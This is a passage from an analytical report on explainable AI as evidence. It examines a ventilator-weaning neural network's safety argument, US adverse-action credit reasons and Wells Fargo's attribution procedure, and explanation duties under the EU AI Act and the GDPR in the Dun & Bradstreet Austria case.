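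This is a reasonable way to discard bad explanations early. If a capable language model can't work out from the screen what would cancel a flag, a busy nurse probably can't either. A success shows much less, because language models can often predict another model's output from general medical knowledge, as the diabetes example in the previous section showed. They also don't get tired, and they can apply a linear formula without being distracted by it. The participants in the apartment experiments missed the extra bathrooms because they had too much to look at, and the people judging plates of food could skip an explanation that seemed like hard work. A simulated nurse reads every word, so testing with one would probably not reveal these problems.

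A team that wants to rely on simulated nurses should first check them against real ones. It could run the same test on both, with several versions of the screen, and see whether the language model ranks the versions in the same order as the nurses do and accepts the same wrong flags. The human results have to be new, because a model trained on text about a published experiment may repeat its findings without simulating anyone. Agreement would support using the simulation only for that kind of screen and task, and the final version would still need a trial with nurses.

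## Evidence from clinical case studies and credit decisions

A case study covers one system, so it reveals less than a large experiment about how people generally use explanations. But it requires evidence for many claims about that system, including the difficult ones. The ventilator study from the first section sets out a safety argument in enough detail to show where its evidence is strong and where it is missing. Credit refusals involve a legal duty to give reasons, and applicants depend on the reasons they receive.

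### When to take a patient off a ventilator

A patient who can't breathe unaided needs a tube in the windpipe. If doctors remove it too early, they may have to put it back urgently. If they leave it in too long, the patient suffers more discomfort and remains at risk of pneumonia. Jia and colleagues therefore required that predictions of readiness for removal be "timely". They trained a neural network on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, to predict from 25 inputs whether a patient would be ready within the next hour.

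They compared it with five other models by AUC-ROC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher readiness score to a randomly chosen record of a ready patient than to a randomly chosen record of a patient who isn't ready. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Model | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network | 0.923 |
| Logistic regression | 0.827 |
| Support vector machine | 0.826 |
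| Decision tree | 0.808 |
| Simpler neural network | 0.784 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.748 |

The convolutional network would put about 92 of 100 such pairs in the right order, compared with 83 for logistic regression. Jia and colleagues chose it for this reason, and wrote that logistic regression would be the right choice if interpretability mattered more. They didn't say how large an advantage justifies giving up an interpretable model. An auditor can therefore confirm that they considered the trade-off, but not that they made the right choice.

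The comparison is a real test, but the network's lead may be smaller than it looks. The random forest did worse than a single decision tree, which is unusual and suggests better tuning might have helped some of the alternatives. The 95% interval for logistic regression is ±0.000, which probably reflects repeated training on the same data rather than how much the result would vary with other patients.

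AUC-ROC also doesn't measure whether predictions are timely. Suppose 1 in 20 hourly records comes from a patient who is ready. A network with an AUC-ROC of about 0.92 could correctly mark 85% of those records as ready and wrongly mark 15% of the others as ready. In 2,000 records, it would make 85 correct "ready" predictions and 285 wrong ones, so roughly three-quarters would be premature. A claim about timeliness needs limits on both premature and late predictions, and the published argument includes neither.

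### How each kind of explanation supported a claim

Jia and colleagues used influential training cases to decide which patients the network should learn from. Some patients had needed the breathing tube again within 48 hours, perhaps because doctors had removed it too early, and a network might learn to repeat that mistake. They trained one network without these patients and another with them. Overall accuracy changed only slightly. They then randomly picked a test case on which the networks disagreed. The network trained without these patients correctly predicted that ventilation should continue, while the other wrongly predicted that the patient was ready to come off the ventilator.

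To find the training cases behind the wrong prediction, they used influence functions. These estimate what would happen if a training case z had slightly more weight, without retraining the network:

helpfulness of z = ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here t is the test case, L is the network's error on a case, and ∇L is how fast that error changes with each of the network's weights. H⁻¹ adjusts for how sharply the training error curves around the current weights. The result is positive if learning more from training case z would reduce the error on t, and negative if it would increase it. Three of the 15 most harmful training cases came from patients who had needed the tube again. Among the most influential records from such patients, more were harmful than helpful, so the researchers kept the version of the network trained without them.

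This is sensible debugging, but it is weak evidence that the chosen network meets the safety requirement. If a fifth of the training cases came from these patients, we would expect three in 15 by chance. The chosen network also got the test case right, and a case it got wrong might have suggested the opposite. A direct test would compare how often each network predicts readiness too early across all test patients, including some who needed the tube again. The researchers had already trained both networks, so this would have taken little extra work.

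The feature scores supported the claim that the network had learned medically valid associations. Jia and colleagues prefer such scores to rules, partly because clinicians can agree more easily on which factors matter than on exact rules. But a ranking contains less information than a rule. Sedation ranked first, which makes medical sense, but it could also have ranked first if the network had learned that *deeper* sedation makes a patient readier. A stronger claim would include the direction of the effect. For example, changing a sedated patient's entry to "alert and calm" should not lower predicted readiness in more than 5% of records.

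The third kind of explanation was the counterfactual, an altered copy of a case that gets a different output. The network predicted that a 78-year-old woman would need more ventilation (a score above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue). The researchers generated three altered copies of her case that reversed this prediction.

| | Original | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
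| Airway pressure setting (PEEP) | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Trial of breathing unaided | No result | Completed | Completed | Completed |
| Ventilator mode | Original mode | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Other changes | None | Breathing rate, arterial oxygen | Six others | Oxygen saturation 98 to 96, volume per breath 541 to 560 |
| Score | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that at least five inputs have to change to reverse this prediction, and they count that as robustness for this patient. However, five is only the smallest number of changes among the copies their software found. All three copies have the same pressure setting, a completed breathing trial and a changed ventilator mode. The third copy's other two changes are small, and the researchers could restore those two values and run the network once. If the score stayed below 0.5, three changes would be enough and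 the conclusion would be false. Thirty runs would cover every smaller combination of the five changes, though not combinations of other inputs.

They also suggest that a clinician could use such copies to work out how to prepare a patient. But the copies describe the network, not the patient, so lowering the pressure setting might change the prediction without making the patient any better able to breathe alone.

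### Which of the ventilator claims had a test

| Claim | Support | Tested or judged |
|---|---|---|
| The network outperforms interpretable models | AUC-ROC | Tested |
| The choice of trained network respects the safety requirement | Influential cases for one test patient | Mostly judged |
| The attribution method is a reasonable choice | Two technical advantages | Judged |
| The feature scores fit clinical evidence | Medical literature and clinicians' opinion | Judged |
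| The counterfactual method is a reasonable choice | It aims for few, small, plausible and varied changes | Judged |
| The prediction for one patient is robust | Three altered copies | Partly tested |
| The data are complete, accurate, balanced and relevant | None in this argument | Neither |
| The software works correctly and reliably | None in this argument | Neither |

Jia and colleagues mark the last two claims as undeveloped. They also say that one patient's case can't show that the whole network is robust.

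Jia and colleagues argue that explanations help to assure safety but aren't enough on their own, for two reasons. Researchers have no agreed measures for choosing between explanation methods, and an explanation describes what a model does without justifying it, so clinicians still have to judge whether the behaviour is acceptable. Jia and colleagues recommend using conventional software checks and mathematical verification alongside explanations.

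The table supports their caution. The performance claim has the strongest test, but it doesn't depend on any explanation. The claims that do are supported mostly by judgement. Expert judgement is legitimate evidence, and clinicians might well have noticed an absurd ranking. But the network was not yet in operation, and as in the retinal diagnosis example, nobody tested whether the explanations improved clinicians' decisions.

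### The US duty to give principal reasons

US lenders have had to explain credit refusals since the 1970s, when most automated decisions came from simple scorecards. A lender that refuses an application, or makes certain unfavourable changes to existing credit, must send the customer an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons.

The official interpretation of the rules, quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, requires the lender's reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must include every factor that was a principal reason, but it doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it can choose its own method of selecting reasons.

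The notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and to help applicants correct errors and improve later applications. A false but innocent-sounding reason would defeat both purposes.

The duty doesn't depend on the type of model. In 2022 the US consumer finance regulator said in guidance that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms. The regulator withdrew the guidance in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues point out that this left the statute and the official interpretation in place. A 2026 rule changed other parts of the regulation but kept the notice requirement.

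### One bank's procedure for choosing reasons

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons automatically, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history. It then starts from a reference profile that the lender would approve, switches the factors to the applicant's values one at a time, and records how much each switch raises the predicted risk of default. It averages each factor's results over every possible order of switching, which gives a form of Shapley value. The factors with the highest averages become the reasons in the notice.

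Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which four factors raise an applicant's risk score, which is the logarithm of the odds of default. A short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 points, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Average attribution | Fall in the score if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
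| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The 4 points appear when the second of the two interacting factors switches. Each factor is second in half of the possible orders, so each gets an average of 2 points. A notice with room for two reasons would therefore list late payments and recent enquiries.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite this choice as a test of faithfulness to show the decisions it involves. The test replaces different groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values and measures how far the score falls. It then computes the correlation between the fall and the share of the notice's reasons that are in the group. With four factors, each single factor and each group of three gets twice the weight of each pair. In the example, the notice about late payments and enquiries has a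 correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.43 for a notice naming the two interacting factors. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the test always ranks notices of equal length in the same order as the bank's averages do.

The choice of reference profile can change the main reason given for a credit denial. Suppose each extra year of credit history lowers an applicant's risk score by 0.1, and each percentage point of available credit in use raises it by 0.02. An applicant has 4 years of history and uses 60% of her credit. Compared with a barely successful applicant who has 5 years and uses 30%, her history adds 0.1 to her score and her use of credit adds 0.6. Compared with an excellent applicant who has 20 years and uses 15%, her history adds 1.6 and her use of credit adds 0.9. The main reason changes from her use of credit, which she can reduce fairly soon, to her short history, which would take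 16 years to reach the reference length.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the legal setting justifies a reference close to the cut-off for approval. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and applicants learn most from seeing where they fell short. The official interpretation gives two example methods. One compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average of all applicants, so the rules support a reference near the cut-off but do not require it. The bank's procedure permits such a reference, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile set at the 75th percentile of each input.

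The setting doesn't determine how to treat factors that act together. Dividing the 4 points between two factors avoids counting the points twice, which is a reason to use the bank's averages. But if the lender's record of the applicant's credit use was wrong, correcting it would lower her score by 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice, and the notice would give her no reason to check that record.

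Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also mislead. If a 4-point penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so both would score zero. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave the question open. A lender could reduce the problem by keeping the averages and naming any factor whose correction alone would reverse the refusal.

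They also leave justifying the test's other choices to future work. Their analysis assumes a fixed number of reasons, but the law forbids leaving out any principal reason. If a notice has room for two reasons and a third factor is almost as important as the second, the lender needs a rule for whether to mention it.

The reconstruction shows where this procedure needs a justification, but not whether the notices sent to applicants are accurate, because Shanklin and colleagues didn't examine any.

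### What European law requires

The EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. *The Explainability Trilemma*, written before the Act's 2026 amendment, quotes Article 13 as requiring such systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Deployers are the organisations that use a system, such as a bank or hospital, so the article concerns professional users more than the people they make decisions about.

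The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. According to the law firm Cobalt, the first group includes creditworthiness assessment and the second includes medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

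Harmonised standards should eventually supply the technical detail, and a company that follows one can presume it complies with the matching legal requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others, so no harmonised standard yet specified how a team could show that a system is "sufficiently transparent".

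Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people seriously harmed by a decision ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, the right covers most systems in Annex III and applies even if a human took part in the decision.

It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. Most of the Act took effect on 2 August 2026, and the amendment doesn't postpone Article 86. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A lender that waits until December 2027 to prepare its explanations is therefore taking a legal risk.

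### A credit score in Vienna

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. In an Austrian dispute, courts examined an explanation that a company had given a customer.

A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court found that this didn't enable her to understand how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at her score. Vienna's city council nevertheless declined to enforce the judgment because it considered the explanation sufficient, although Dun & Bradstreet had added nothing since the court's decision.

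The Viennese court that heard her challenge to the council's decision found a more serious problem. The information she had received showed a very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal. The court could see this without access to the model by comparing the explanation with the decision, but it couldn't determine the cause that way. Dun & Bradstreet might have described its calculation wrongly or shown her a different profile from the one the phone company used.

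The court also appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert's list amounts to a plan for an audit:

- the woman's personal data used in the calculation
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value
- scores from the six months before and after hers, produced by the same rule.

With the first four items, she could recalculate her score. The last item guards against a formula invented afterwards, because it is much harder to invent one that reproduces a year of scores than one that reproduces a single score. The judgment doesn't report that anyone carried out these checks.

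The Viennese court referred the legal questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, even when these are complex. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company can't meet the duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the woman how far different data would have changed the result.

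The ruling didn't adopt the expert's list as a general requirement. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the protected information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. The regulator or court could also use the protected information to test the explanation, but the ruling requires it only to weigh the competing interests.

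The Court's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that such rulings interpret the law and leave the national court to decide the dispute. The ruling is therefore strong evidence of what the law requires, but the Court did not find that Dun & Bradstreet's explanation was false.

### Which duties name something testable

| Duty | What a test could refute | What the wording leaves open |
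|---|---|---|
| US principal reasons | The model scored every factor in the notice | Which factors are principal when they interact |
| GDPR right to an explanation | The company applied the stated procedure to the stated data | How much detail is enough, and how to measure intelligibility |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Staff can interpret the outputs and use them appropriately | Which tasks they must manage, and how often they must succeed |
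| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system played the stated role in the decision | Which elements are the main ones, and how clear the account must be |

The US duty includes the most easily tested property, which is that a stated reason must refer to something the model used. The bank in the first section told an applicant that her income was too low, although its model didn't use income. An inspector could refute that reason by reading the model's list of inputs. Checking whether a reason was a *principal* one requires a reference profile and a rule for handling interactions between inputs, both of which the lender has to choose and defend.

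The GDPR duty also concerns faithfulness, because the explanation must match the procedure the company applied. The form of explanation the Court suggested is especially easy to check. If a company tells a customer that an extra year at her current address would have changed the result, a regulator can change that entry in a copy of her record and run the model again. Rao's impossibility theorem doesn't rule out such a statement, because the statement doesn't describe the whole model.

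Article 13 is more specific than the word "explainable" because it names an audience and something the audience must be able to do. A hospital could test whether a system meets it by using the claims about nurses in earlier sections, but would have to set the pass rate itself. Under Article 86, a bank might explain that a loan officer made the decision and treated the AI's score as advice. An auditor could check how often officers decide against the score. If they followed it in all of 1,000 cases, including some where other evidence supported the opposite decision, the bank's account of the system's role would be hard to believe.

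Guidance for medical devices can be even harder to test. *The Explainability Trilemma* quotes joint guidance from the US, Canadian and UK regulators that manufacturers should communicate how a model reaches its outputs "when this information is available and easily understood". The manufacturer of an opaque ventilator model could reply that no such information is available, and no test of an explanation would show that it had failed to follow the guidance.

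### From single cases to general claims

Cases like these are good evidence of feasibility. Jia and colleagues showed that a team can build three kinds of explanation into a safety argument for a neural network. The Wells Fargo procedure shows how a lender could turn attribution scores into a short list of reasons.

These cases also expose missing claims. The ventilator argument needs a limit on premature predictions, and a credit notice needs a rule for factors that act together. The Vienna dispute suggests a claim that developers could easily overlook, namely that the explanation describes the same profile that led to the decision. A single case is enough to justify adding such a claim to an argument pattern, because it shows how the argument can fail.

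A single case can't show that explanations generally make patients safer or lending fairer, and none of these cases compares outcomes with and without them. Researchers also choose which systems to write about, and disputes reach court because somebody complained. An applicant who receives a false but plausible reason may never suspect that it's false, so court cases can't show how common such reasons are.

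A regulator could test whether one lender's stated reasons for refusing credit are accurate by drawing refusals at random and rerunning the model that made them. If it checked 299 notices and every stated reason passed, it could reject an error rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. The regulator would first have to publish its definition of a principal reason, including the reference profile, or the lender could dispute every failure. The result would apply only to that lender's notices for the period sampled. To learn whether the notices help people, the regulator could randomly assign some refused applicants to receive a clearer version and compare how many errors each group finds in its credit records.
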